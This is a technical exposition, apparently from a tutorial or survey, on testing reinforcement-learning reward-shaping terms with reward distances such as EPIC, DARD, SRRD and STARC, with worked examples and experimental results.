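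The state and action distributions for canonicalization came from the same rollouts as the coverage distribution and changed along with it, so the study can't separate their effects.

### Mirage

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the opposite side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and the expert is even less likely to because the state is not near the best route to the goal.

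Under expert rollouts, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Under random rollouts, Mirage looks about twice as close to the true reward as the best learned reward does. The mixture of expert and random steps works much better as a test because the expert steps often take the agent around the wall and the random steps then take it away from the goal. Under the mixture, Mirage's distance is 397, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward, and agents trained on these two rewards did about equally badly.

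The difference between Mirage and the true reward can be seen as a shaping term that gives a bonus for being in one small region. It isn't potential-based, because an agent can stay there and keep collecting the bonus. Designers can easily create a term like this by accident when they add bonuses for novelty or for reaching subgoals.

An average over transitions can hide such a bonus even when the sample includes it. If one transition in 10,000 earns a bonus of 1, the bonus has a root mean square of only 0.01. But a sample of 32,768 independent transitions would include at least one of these with a probability of about 96%. It is therefore worth reporting the largest value of C(F) as well as the average. (Transitions from the same rollout are not independent, so the real probability is lower.)

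A wide confidence interval can also be a warning that the estimate may depend on a few rare transitions. Under random rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage runs from 3.5 to 35.2, while the intervals for the learned rewards are within 1% of their means. Under expert rollouts, the upper end of the Mirage interval is only 0.09, so there is no such warning.

### Deliberately bad samples

Gleave and colleagues also tried four distributions that would be poor choices for a real test. *Shuffled* draws states, actions and next states independently from random rollouts. *Ind* draws every component of the state and next state from a normal distribution, which gives physically impossible transitions. *Jail* confines a random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away. *Wrong corner* follows a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal. The distances are again multiplied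 by 1,000.

| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The paper's figures show EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changing under two of these distributions, not one as the text states, because the AIRL rewards also swap places under Wrong corner.

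A bad sample can make a good reward look bad. In Jail, the regression reward looks almost as bad as the worst reward, probably because the true reward varies so little inside the square that the correlation mostly measures small errors in the network. Under Ind, the regression reward is eleven times as far from the true reward as under random rollouts, presumably because the network receives inputs unlike its training data. A bad sample can also make a bad reward look perfect. Mirage passes in three of the four columns.

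### The dilemma of impossible transitions

Most of the transitions in EPIC's averages may be impossible. Gleave and colleagues defend including them because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment, for instance if someone removes a wall. A shaping term that is potential-based on every pair of states still leaves the optimal policies unchanged after any such change.

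*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* objects that a network trained on a home robot's experience, for example, has no reliable output for a transition in which the robot teleports across the room. If the test includes such transitions, it may reject a shaping term because of values that no agent will ever receive. Excluding them avoids this problem, but the result may then no longer hold if the dynamics change.

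The good results for learned rewards in PointMaze may not carry over to shaping terms. The true reward in PointMaze depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, so the learned rewards mostly ignore the next state, and sampling an impossible one does little harm. A shaping term normally has to depend on the next state, so we should expect impossible transitions to do more harm.

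### DARD: sampling next states from a model

The paper's alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Draw random actions, then let X be a next state that the model gives from s, and Y one that it gives from s'. The transformed term is

C_T(F)(s,a,s') = F(s,a,s') + E[γF(s',A,Y) − F(s,A,X) − γF(X,A,Y)].

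DARD applies this to two rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the results, as EPIC does. Both average the curl over diamonds with the routes s→s'→Y and s→X→Y, but EPIC draws X and Y from anywhere, while DARD draws them from states the agent can reach in one step from s and s', respectively. Potential shaping cancels for the same reason as before.

In the running example, suppose the model samples at random from the available moves. EPIC uses uniform averages. The table compares the two methods on the faulty term and on the earlier network, whose only error is that its output is 0.3 too high on the impossible transition C→B.

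| Transition | EPIC, faulty term | DARD, faulty term | EPIC, one bad value | DARD, one bad value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0 |
| A→B | 0 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0 |
| B→A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| B→C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C→A | −0.1 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |

Both methods detect the missing discount. The bad value affects all five transitions under EPIC but only one under DARD.

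"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD in the robot-arm task Reacher and in Bouncing Balls, where an agent travels to a goal while avoiding moving balls. The experiments compare several rewards with the true one. These are the results under random rollouts, multiplied by 1,000:

| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
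| True reward plus potential shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 0 | 529 |
| Regression on possible transitions | 28.4 | 690 | 49.7 | 182 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 12.3 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 63.5 | 165 |

The noisy reward matches the shaped one on every possible transition, yet EPIC places it far from the true reward. The two regression rows show that this happens because EPIC's averages include shuffled transitions, some of which are impossible. When the network was trained on similarly shuffled transitions, the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 690 to 14.4. Such training could therefore fix the problem, but someone has to supply correct rewards for the impossible transitions.

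In Reacher, EPIC also ranks the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although agents trained on the preference reward did much worse. DARD ranks the two correctly.

These environments somewhat favour DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the networks squared distances between s and s' as inputs because these distances become extreme on impossible transitions. They also lengthened the time between states in Reacher so that nearby transitions would have more distinct rewards.

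### What DARD can miss

DARD still uses some impossible transitions. The model gives Y as a next state from s', not from X, so the agent may be unable to go from X to Y. In the running example, DARD's averages include three of the four impossible transitions (A→C, B→B and C→B). The DARD paper attributes the gap between the two regression rewards in Reacher to this problem. A tester who builds diamonds by hand can avoid it by choosing a Y that the agent can reach from both s' and X, if one exists.

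Unlike EPIC's canonicalization, DARD's transformation also changes which policies a reward favours, because its last part depends on s and s' together and generally can't be written as a discounted difference of potentials. Repeating A→B→A forever is worth 0.53 more than staying at A under the faulty term, but only 0.29 more under its DARD transform. We therefore can't use the transformed term to calculate how much the agent gains from a fault.

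The paper proves that potential shaping always makes C_T(F) zero, but not the converse. The converse holds for a bounded F if γ is below 1 and C_T(F) is zero on every pair of states, including pairs with no possible transition between them. We can add a potential-based term to F that leaves C_T(F) unchanged and makes the average of F over the model's next states zero from every state. The formula then sets each value of the adjusted F equal to γ times an average of other values, which is only possible if they are all zero, so the original F must be potential-based.

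If C_T(F) is zero only on the possible transitions, F may still not be potential-based. In the running example, let F be 0.9 on A→B and 0 on the other four possible transitions. Let its values on the impossible transitions B→B, A→C and C→B be −1.1, 2 and 0.9. C_T(F) is then zero on all five possible transitions, even though the agent receives 0.9 every time it goes from A to B and back. A network is unlikely to produce this combination by chance, but a zero from DARD does not prove that F is potential-based.

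DARD can also be less sensitive than EPIC when each step is short. For the missing discount, C_T(F) equals (1 − γ) times the difference between the potential of s' and the average potential of the next states from s. Suppose γ = 0.99, the potential changes by 10 per metre, and a robot moves at most 1 centimetre per step in a room 5 metres wide. Two next states from the same position are at most 2 centimetres apart, so DARD's values can't exceed 0.002. EPIC compares states across the whole room, and its values can differ by up to 0.5.

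The same weakness appeared when the researchers tried DARD in PointMaze. Under random rollouts, a regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made the time steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. They conclude that DARD is sensitive to noise in the reward when nearby transitions have almost the same value.

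If F is potential-based on every pair of states, the test gives zero even when the transition model is completely wrong. If F is potential-based only on possible transitions, a model that predicts impossible next states can cause a false alarm. A bad model can also hide faults. If a driving model never predicts collisions, the test may miss faults that affect only collisions, unless the log contains some.

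Learned transition models gave nearly the same distances in Bouncing Balls, but in Reacher under expert rollouts, the distance of the regression reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The model predicted movements that were too large, which took the arm clearly out of range of the target, where the learned reward was more accurate.

### When only a sparse log is available

EPIC and DARD assume that the tester can call F on new transitions. A log contains values of F only for the transitions that occurred, which may be a tiny fraction of all combinations of state, action and next state. A 20 × 20 grid with four moves per cell has 640,000 such combinations, but at most 1,600 of them can occur if the moves are deterministic.

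If the averaged states and next states differ in distribution but every pair has a value, all that remains of the shaping under EPIC is a constant, which the Pearson distance ignores. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that missing transitions do more damage. Suppose the tester still divides each sum by the full number of samples, and the log contains a fraction u of the transitions needed from s' and a fraction v of those needed from s. For a potential-based term, the remainder then includes

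γ(1 − u)Φ(s') − (1 − v)Φ(s)

which varies between transitions and can look like a fault. If no such transitions are in the log, u and v are zero and this is the original shaping term, so the averages have removed none of it.

The correct term in the running example fails badly under these conditions. If we know its values only on the five possible transitions and still divide by three when averaging over next states, its canonicalized value is 0.67 on A→B and −0.93 on C→A. Both should be zero, and both are larger in magnitude than any value the missing discount produces with complete data. Dividing by the number of recorded transitions doesn't fix this, because the average potential of the recorded next states still differs from one starting state to another. The values then range from −0.67 to 0.64.

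Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated the effect of missing transitions, using eight states, one action, γ = 0.5 and random potentials of magnitude up to 20. The canonicalized reward of one transition should have been the same in all 1,000 simulations. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

### SRRD: more terms to cancel the remainder

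To reduce this problem, they propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which builds its averages from the transitions that follow one another in the log. Let S1 be the next states from s', and S2 the non-terminal next states from s. S3 contains all starting states in the sample and S4 the states that follow them. The first four parts of the formula resemble EPIC's:

F(s,a,s') + E[γF(s',A,S1) − F(s,A,S2) − γF(S3,A,S4)]

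For a potential-based F, these parts leave the average of γ²Φ(S1) − γ²Φ(S4) + γΦ(S3) − γΦ(S2). SRRD adds four more parts to cancel it. With S5 as the states that follow S1, and S6 as those that follow S2, they are

E[γ²F(S1,A,S5) − γ²F(S4,A,S5) − γF(S2,A,S6) + γF(S3,A,S6)].

The first added part, for example, contributes −γ²Φ(S1), which cancels the leftover potential of S1, and γ³Φ(S5), which the next part cancels. The whole remainder disappears if F is defined on every pair the formula uses.

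A log often lacks some of these pairs, most likely those from S3 to S6 and from S4 to S5, because neither set of next states was chosen to follow its starting states. The log should still contain some of those, since S3 includes S2 and S4 includes S1.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error that missing pairs can cause, relative to the size of the canonicalized base reward. If P is the largest absolute potential and Z is the largest absolute base reward, the bound is P/(3Z) for SRRD, 2P/(3Z) for DARD and P/Z for EPIC. The theorem applies when the two rewards being compared differ only by potential shaping and have the same recorded transitions. It also assumes that the log contains nearly all the pairs in which the next states do follow the starting states.

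The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of SRRD's advantage in the theorem seems to come from a larger divisor. If the unreliable pairs are missing altogether, the part of the remainder that varies between transitions is, in all three methods, a difference between two discounted potentials or averages of potentials, so its size is at most 2P. The three bounds are 2P divided by 6Z, 3Z and 2Z, where 6, 3 and 2 are the numbers of parts left in each formula. The bounds also don't apply to a test of F alone, which has no base reward to divide by.

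The experiments give more direct support. Nyanhongo and colleagues created pairs of equivalent rewards, whose correct distance is 0, in a 20 × 20 grid world and a 20 × 20 version of Bouncing Balls. They sampled each reward with between 1 and 2,000 rollouts of a random policy and averaged the distances over 200 trials. When the agent made a random jump with probability 0.1, SRRD approached 0 at lower coverage than DARD or EPIC. Without random jumps, coverage stayed below 10% however many rollouts they used. SRRD was then clearly the best, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance without canonicalization.

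They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known labels. They repeated the experiment 200 times, with 70% of the rewards for training and 30% for testing. These are the accuracies for manually specified rewards in three of their seven domains:

| Domain | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
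| Bouncing Balls | 46.5% | 47.3% | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| StarCraft II | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |

Across 28 combinations of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate at recognising agents than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its lead was generally smaller for rewards learned from demonstrations, which may also contain shaping that isn't potential-based. These results are only indirect evidence about a test for shaping, because a distance can separate agents well without being exactly zero for equivalent rewards.

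To test a single shaping term from a log, fitting a potential is usually better than using SRRD. The fit uses only logged values, and if each state has a separate potential, a correct term leaves no residual no matter how many transitions are missing. SRRD is more useful for comparing many rewards, where fitting a potential for each pair would take too long.

### Choosing the samples

If F is a formula in code, the tester can call it on any pair of states and expect a sensible value. EPIC with broad distributions is then a good first test, and if it gives zero on every pair, the result still holds when the dynamics change. If the test fails, the tester can use diamonds or a fitted potential to check whether the fault affects any transition that can occur in the environment.

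If F is a neural network and the dynamics will stay the same, the test should use transitions like those F was trained on. Diamonds made only of possible transitions are safest, because a clear gap in one is conclusive. DARD is a reasonable alternative when the tester has a good transition model and nearby transitions have clearly different values. If the dynamics may change, the test should also include transitions that could become possible. An unreliable value on one of these is a real fault, because an agent may eventually receive it.

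A tester who has only a log can use it best by fitting a potential, but no calculation can make up for transitions missing from the log.

In all these cases, the coverage sample should include the places the trained policy might go. Before training, a mixture of expert and random behaviour is a sensible guess at those places. The mixture should include a wide range of actions, since a learning agent tries many that an expert would not. Designers can also add rollouts that start near every bonus in the shaping term, which would have exposed Mirage.

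After training on R + F, the tester should add the new agent's transitions to the log and rerun the test. In the running example, one lap by the circling agent adds A→B and B→C. The routes B→A→A and B→C→A then form a diamond with a gap of 0.2, so the faulty term fails the test.

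## Tests that use the environment's dynamics

The tests so far depend on which transitions are possible, but not on how probable they are. If the tester also knows the probabilities and they will stay the same, a more lenient test is possible, because some terms that aren't potential-based still cannot change how policies rank.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and either button opens the door to room X or room Y with equal probability. A shaping term gives 1 if the first button leads to X, −1 if it leads to Y, and 0 for the second button. The term isn't potential-based, because its value for reaching X depends on the button. But its average value for the first button is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as for the second, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

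*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls changes like this one *S'-redistribution*, where S' is the next state. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same expected value over the next states. Whether they do depends on the exact transition probabilities. If the first button led to X 60% of the time, the same term would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per press, which might be enough to change the agent's choice.

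S'-redistribution also includes any change to the reward of a transition that has probability zero. The network whose only error is on the impossible transition C→B is therefore harmless by this standard, although it failed the EPIC test. Where the next state is certain, redistribution can't change the reward of any transition that happens, so the faulty term in the running example is still faulty.

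"Harmless" here refers to expected returns. A term like the one for the buttons still adds random rewards, which could slow learning.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S'-redistribution.

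It follows that F preserves the ranking for every base reward exactly when it is the sum of a potential-based term and a term whose expected value is zero for every state and action. Such a sum shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. No other F works, because F must also preserve the ranking when the base reward is zero. All policies tie under that reward, so they must also tie under F alone. By the theorem, F can then differ from the zero reward only by shaping and redistribution, since scaling zero leaves it zero.

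Preserving the whole ranking is a stricter requirement than preserving the optimal policies. In the running example, let the base reward be 1 for staying at A and 0 for everything else. The loops A→B→A and A→B→C→A then tie at 0. The faulty term changes the ranking by putting the longer loop ahead of the shorter one, but staying at A is still optimal.

### The advantage of the shaping term

Skalse and colleagues give a formula, *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL), that removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution. For any fixed policy π, V(s) is the expected discounted total of F that an agent collects by following π from s.

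The first step is to use V as a potential and form F(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s). Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to F lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, because the added terms telescope. This changes γV(s') − V(s) by −γΦ(s') + Φ(s), which cancels the addition.

Then average over the next states that can follow s and a. This removes redistribution, which leaves V unchanged because V depends only on expected rewards. The result is

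VAL(F)(s,a) = E[F(s,a,S') + γV(S')] − V(s).

The expectation is the shaping total for taking action a once and then following π, while V(s) is the total for following π from the start. Their difference, VAL(F), is called the *advantage* of a in reinforcement learning. It is the expected extra shaping reward from departing from π for one step.

The test is whether every action has zero advantage in every state. If it does, the formula rearranges to

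E[F(s,a,S')] = V(s) − γE[V(S')],

so F is potential-based on average over the next states, with potential −V. The choice of π doesn't affect the verdict. If each action has only one possible next state, the test is exactly the test for the potential-based form on the possible transitions.

In the running example, let π go straight to A and stay there. Both the correct and the faulty term then give V = 0 at A, −1 at B and −2 at C, since they agree on transitions into A. The faulty term has advantages of

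- 1 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = 0.1 for A→B
- 1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = 0.2 for B→C

and zero for the other transitions, which are the ones π uses. The correct term has zero advantage everywhere.

The advantages also bound how much base reward an agent can lose when trained to optimality on R + F. The loss is at most the largest difference in shaping total between two policies with the same start. Any policy's shaping total is V at the starting state plus the discounted advantages it collects, so this difference cannot exceed the largest advantage minus the smallest, divided by 1 − γ. For the faulty term, this bound is 0.2/0.1 = 2, while the true maximum difference is about 1.03.

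If the base reward is known, the tester can compare its advantages with those of F. Under the same π, the earlier base reward, which gives r for staying at A, has advantages of −1.9r for A→B and −0.9r for B→C. Adding those of the faulty term gives 0.1 − 1.9r and 0.2 − 0.9r. If r is above about 0.22, both sums are negative and π is still the only optimal policy. At r = 0.05, both are positive and the agent circles forever. Skalse and Abate prove a general condition of this form for two rewards to have the same optimal policies: under the new reward, every action that was optimal must have zero advantage, and every other action must have a negative advantage.

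### Turning advantages into a distance

The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards in three steps:

1. **Canonicalize.** Apply a linear map that changes a reward only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways. VAL is one such map.
2. **Normalize.** Divide each result by its size, unless it is zero. This removes differences of scale.
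3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalized results.

With r = 1, VAL assigns A→B and B→C the values −1.9 and −0.9 under the base reward, and −1.8 and −0.7 under R + F. Dividing each pair by its Euclidean length gives (−0.904, −0.428) and (−0.932, −0.362). Half the Euclidean distance between these is 0.036, on a scale from 0 to 1. With r = 0.05, this half-distance is 0.85.

Another way to canonicalize is to pick the smallest of all the rewards that differ from the original by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one is smallest if size is the square root of a weighted sum of squares. When every move has a certain outcome, this is the residual from the least-squares fit. With random outcomes, weighting each by its probability turns the problem into a fit to expected values, which minimizes the sum of

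[E[F(s,a,S')] − γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s)]²

over states and actions. The minimal version gives tighter guarantees than VAL, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments as too expensive to compute.

### What each distance guarantees

Let R be the reward we care about, R' the reward used for training, and D the distance between them. *Regret* is the return under R that the agent loses by following one policy instead of another. The *range* of R is the return of its best policy minus that of its worst. U and L are positive constants, and U may differ between rows.

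| Distance | Bound on regret | Change of policy | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, Gleave and colleagues | At most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ) | From the optimum for R to the optimum for R' | Any, but K depends on the transitions these policies make |
| EPIC, Skalse and colleagues | At most U‖R‖D | Any change that does not lower the return under R' | Any, with the same U |
| STARC | At most U × range × D | Any change that does not lower the return under R' | The one used to compute D |
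| STARC | At least L × range × D | At least one such change | The one used to compute D |

Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if it has the upper bound in the third row and *complete* if it has the lower bound in the fourth. They prove that every STARC metric is both when there are finitely many states and actions. Any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other.

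The upper bound uses the same limit as the bound for residuals. If two standardized rewards differ by at most ε on every transition, a change of policy that does not lower the return under one reward can lower the return under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The rest of the proof converts this limit back to the original scale of R.

For the lower bound, we describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, discounting later visits. In the running example with r = 1 and a start at A, let x be the discounted count for A→B and y the discounted count for B→C. The return is 10 − 1.9x − 0.9y under the base reward and 10 − 1.8x − 0.7y under R + F. If x falls by 0.07 and y rises by 0.18, the return under R + F does not change, but the base return falls by 0.029. Such a trade exists unless the two rewards weight the counts in the same proportions, and the loss can be greater when the proportions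 differ more.

EPIC's upper bounds use the size of R instead of its range, and the size can be huge when the range is tiny. Suppose two rewards both include the random ±1 for the first button, but one adds 0.01 for pressing it and the other subtracts 0.01. Their EPIC distance is very small because their values are nearly equal, but they rank the buttons in opposite orders. An agent trained on the wrong one picks the worse button and loses everything it could have gained by choosing well. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that no *EPIC-like* metric, one that removes potential shaping but not redistribution, is sound.

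### Why EPIC has no lower bound

Skalse and colleagues use a pair of rewards to prove that no EPIC-like metric is complete. Both rewards are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in state A. The first then gives 1 if the agent ends up in A and 0.1 if it ends up in B, and the second swaps these values. Whatever the transition probabilities, both rank policies by how often the agent takes that action in A, or rank all policies equally if the action can't lead to A or B. The two rewards therefore agree on the ranking in every environment. But potential shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other, so every EPIC-like metric puts a positive distance between them.

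Gleave and colleagues had already written that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, where regret is zero however different the rewards are. (Strictly, this requires rewards that do not depend on the action, but such rewards are enough to make the point.)

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for STARC, because a STARC distance is computed for one environment. In the environment with random jumps, every reward that ignores the action has zero advantage everywhere, so the STARC distance between any two of them is zero. Gleave and colleagues rule out a single distance, chosen without knowing the dynamics, that gives a lower bound in every environment.

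The example with the swapped values shows a further weakness of EPIC. The distance between those two rewards is positive, but there is no regret in any environment. A positive EPIC distance between R and R + F therefore does not prove that F does harm with that R.

Skalse and colleagues show that DARD, which uses the environment's dynamics, also lacks the lower bound. Their example has three states in a ring, and the agent's action has no effect. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can still have a positive DARD distance.

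### Results in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures track regret in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards and found the optimal policy for each reward. For each pair, they calculated how much return each policy lost under the other reward, as a share of that reward's range, and averaged the two losses.

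The table gives the correlation between distance and regret when both the normalization and the distance use sums of squares. In the last column, the sums weight each transition by its probability.

| Canonicalization | Unweighted | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 |
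| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 |

VAL comes first in both columns, but weighting by probability closes more than half the gap between EPIC and VAL. Much of VAL's lead therefore seems to come from ignoring transitions that are impossible or very unlikely. With sums of absolute values instead of squares, VAL reaches 0.873. The best result overall, 0.876, comes from a version of VAL that omits the averaging step and is not strictly a STARC metric. Normalization matters more than any of these choices, because no version of VAL exceeds 0.171 without it.

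The setup probably favours VAL. The researchers drew most reward values independently for each combination of state, action and next state, and each action had about five likely next states on average. Much of the difference between two such rewards averages out over the next states, and VAL is designed to remove the part that averages out. A typical shaping term varies more smoothly, so VAL's advantage could be smaller there. The study also measured how well distances track regret, not how well they detect whether a shaping term is exactly harmless.

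### The cost of policy evaluation

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that VAL needs a value function V, and that computing V requires evaluating a policy. In small environments the evaluation is iterative and can take about as long as finding an optimal policy. In large ones it requires training a neural network. They find this somewhat contradictory, since comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid the computation needed to learn policies. Skalse and colleagues say their metrics take little computation, and point out that VAL needs only samples from the environment, which any reinforcement learner already has.

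For a single shaping term, estimating V may take little effort, because the tester can choose a convenient π. In the running example, a policy that goes straight to A gives V after one step. Accuracy is a more serious problem when V comes from a neural network. If F is potential-based, V equals −Φ, so learning V means fitting a potential, with the same risk of false alarms. An error of up to e in V can change an advantage by up to (1 + γ)e, which can easily hide a missing discount when γ is close to 1.

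Skalse and colleagues suggest that V could also be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the computation easy. If that environment moves between states by random jumps, V can be computed from the averages in EPIC's formula, without training. This still removes potential shaping, but it does not always remove redistribution, despite their claim that any environment will do. In the running example, the bad value on C→B would enter V again, because a random jump can go from C to B.

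If the tester can restore the environment to a saved state, rollouts can replace the network. The tester tries each action from that state, follows π afterwards, and compares the discounted shaping totals. Unlike equal-length routes, these runs don't have to end in the same state, because discounting shrinks the effect of the last state's potential. At γ = 0.99, that potential is scaled to 0.1% of its value after about 700 steps. If both the environment and π are deterministic, one run per action is enough. Otherwise the tester has to average many runs, and the noise in those averages limits how small a fault the test can detect.

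## Training with and without the term

In the rollouts above, the agent follows a policy that the tester chose. A more familiar check is to train some agents on the base reward R and others on R + F, then score both groups on R alone. Including F in the score would be misleading, because an agent can earn a high shaped return mostly from F.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compares training with and without a learned shaping term. The agents controlled simulated robot arms in tasks such as opening a window, and earned a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. One group trained on this sparse reward alone. The other groups used a hand-written dense reward, a reward learned from a vision-language model's preferences between images, or a potential-based term with a similar learned model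 as its potential. All groups used the same learning algorithm. The score was the discounted return under the sparse reward, which, unlike a success rate, falls when an agent takes longer than necessary to succeed.

Both groups should have the same number of training steps and the same random seeds, which fix the initial network weights and the random choices during training. Both should also get the same number of tuning trials. Using identical settings can be unfair, because shaping changes the size of the returns the agent has to estimate, so a learning rate that suits R may not suit R + F.

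The scores should come from the end of training, once the learning curves are flat. Potential-based shaping can change how fast an agent learns without changing which policies are optimal, so the early part of the curves shows whether F speeds up learning, not whether it preserves the optimal policies.

Even a careful comparison shows only how one algorithm behaves in one environment with one base reward. Gleave and colleagues discuss the same method for judging learned rewards and point out that it can lead researchers to accept a bad reward or reject a good one.

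### Why a pass is weak evidence

In the running example, let R give a reward of r for staying at A and zero otherwise, and let F be the faulty term, which omits the discount. The table shows the optimal behaviour under R + F. Under R alone, it is optimal to stay at A and to go from B to A, whatever the value of r.

| r | Return for staying at A | Return for circling | Best move from A | Best move from B |
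|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.03 | Stay | To A |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.03 | Stay | To C |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.03 | To B | To C |

At r = 1, both groups learn the same policy, so the faulty term passes. At r = 0.05, it clearly fails. At r = 0.15, the result depends on where the episodes start. From B, the agent gets a shaped return of 0.35 if it goes straight to A and stays there, but 0.415 if it goes through C first, so it takes the detour and loses a tenth of its base return. If every episode starts at A, the two groups behave identically, so the test misses the fault.

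Changing the dynamics can also reveal a difference between two rewards that did not appear in training. The Path and Cliff rewards, for example, have different optimal policies only if the agent may slip. If it may, the best policy for Cliff switches from the middle row to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4.

The robot experiments show that whether a learned term passes the test can depend on which tasks are tried. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned reward directly, without turning it into a potential-based term, it helped about as much as the potential-based version in opening a window and a microwave. But it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch.

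Training another group on F alone improves the comparison and takes little extra work. If F is potential-based, every long run from the same starting state has almost the same discounted total, so the agent has nothing to learn. With the faulty term, an agent that starts at A learns to circle, and the fault is easier to see because there is no base reward.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

A term can be exactly potential-based and still make training go badly. Wiewiora (2003) explained why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. His proof is for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a) of the return for taking action a in state s. After each transition, the agent moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to every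 initial estimate for s and training on R alone.

A poor potential is therefore like a poor set of initial estimates. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start too low, but grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment is deterministic.

In the running example, a correct term can cause an extreme failure that looks exactly like the damage from a faulty one. Subtracting 10 from all three potentials makes the shaping 1 for staying at A and 1.9 for going to B. Every estimate starts at 0, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest estimate. If it tries A→B first, that estimate becomes and stays positive, while the estimate for staying remains 0. The agent therefore never tries staying and never earns any base reward, whatever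 the value of r.

Adding 10 to the original potentials instead makes the shaped reward negative on every transition for any r below 1. Each action then looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries them all and eventually settles on staying at A. Random exploration would eventually lead the first agent to do the same, but perhaps not before training ends.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) studied the effect of adding a constant to the potential in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the shaped reward by b on every step that does not end the episode. If all value estimates start at q, the first update raises an estimate only when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. Ideally, the shaped reward is above this threshold on steps towards higher potential and below it on all other steps. If R is c on every ordinary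 step, b = (1 − γ)q − c comes closest to this.

The first experiments used a grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide in that grid. The base reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, only the agents with the matching shift reached the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. The others' performance did not improve.

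Agents can fail to converge quickly even when the potential is the true optimal value function. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents shaped with this potential did not converge within 100,000 steps if their value estimates started at −1 or 1. Agents whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, although their performance took much longer to become stable.

The effect also appeared with neural networks, in averages over ten runs. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shaping with a shift of zero or below beat training without shaping. With a positive shift, performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. These effects are partly due to how the episodes end. A tester who saw only the failed runs would probably blame the shaping term, even though the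 shift doesn't change how the potential ranks states.

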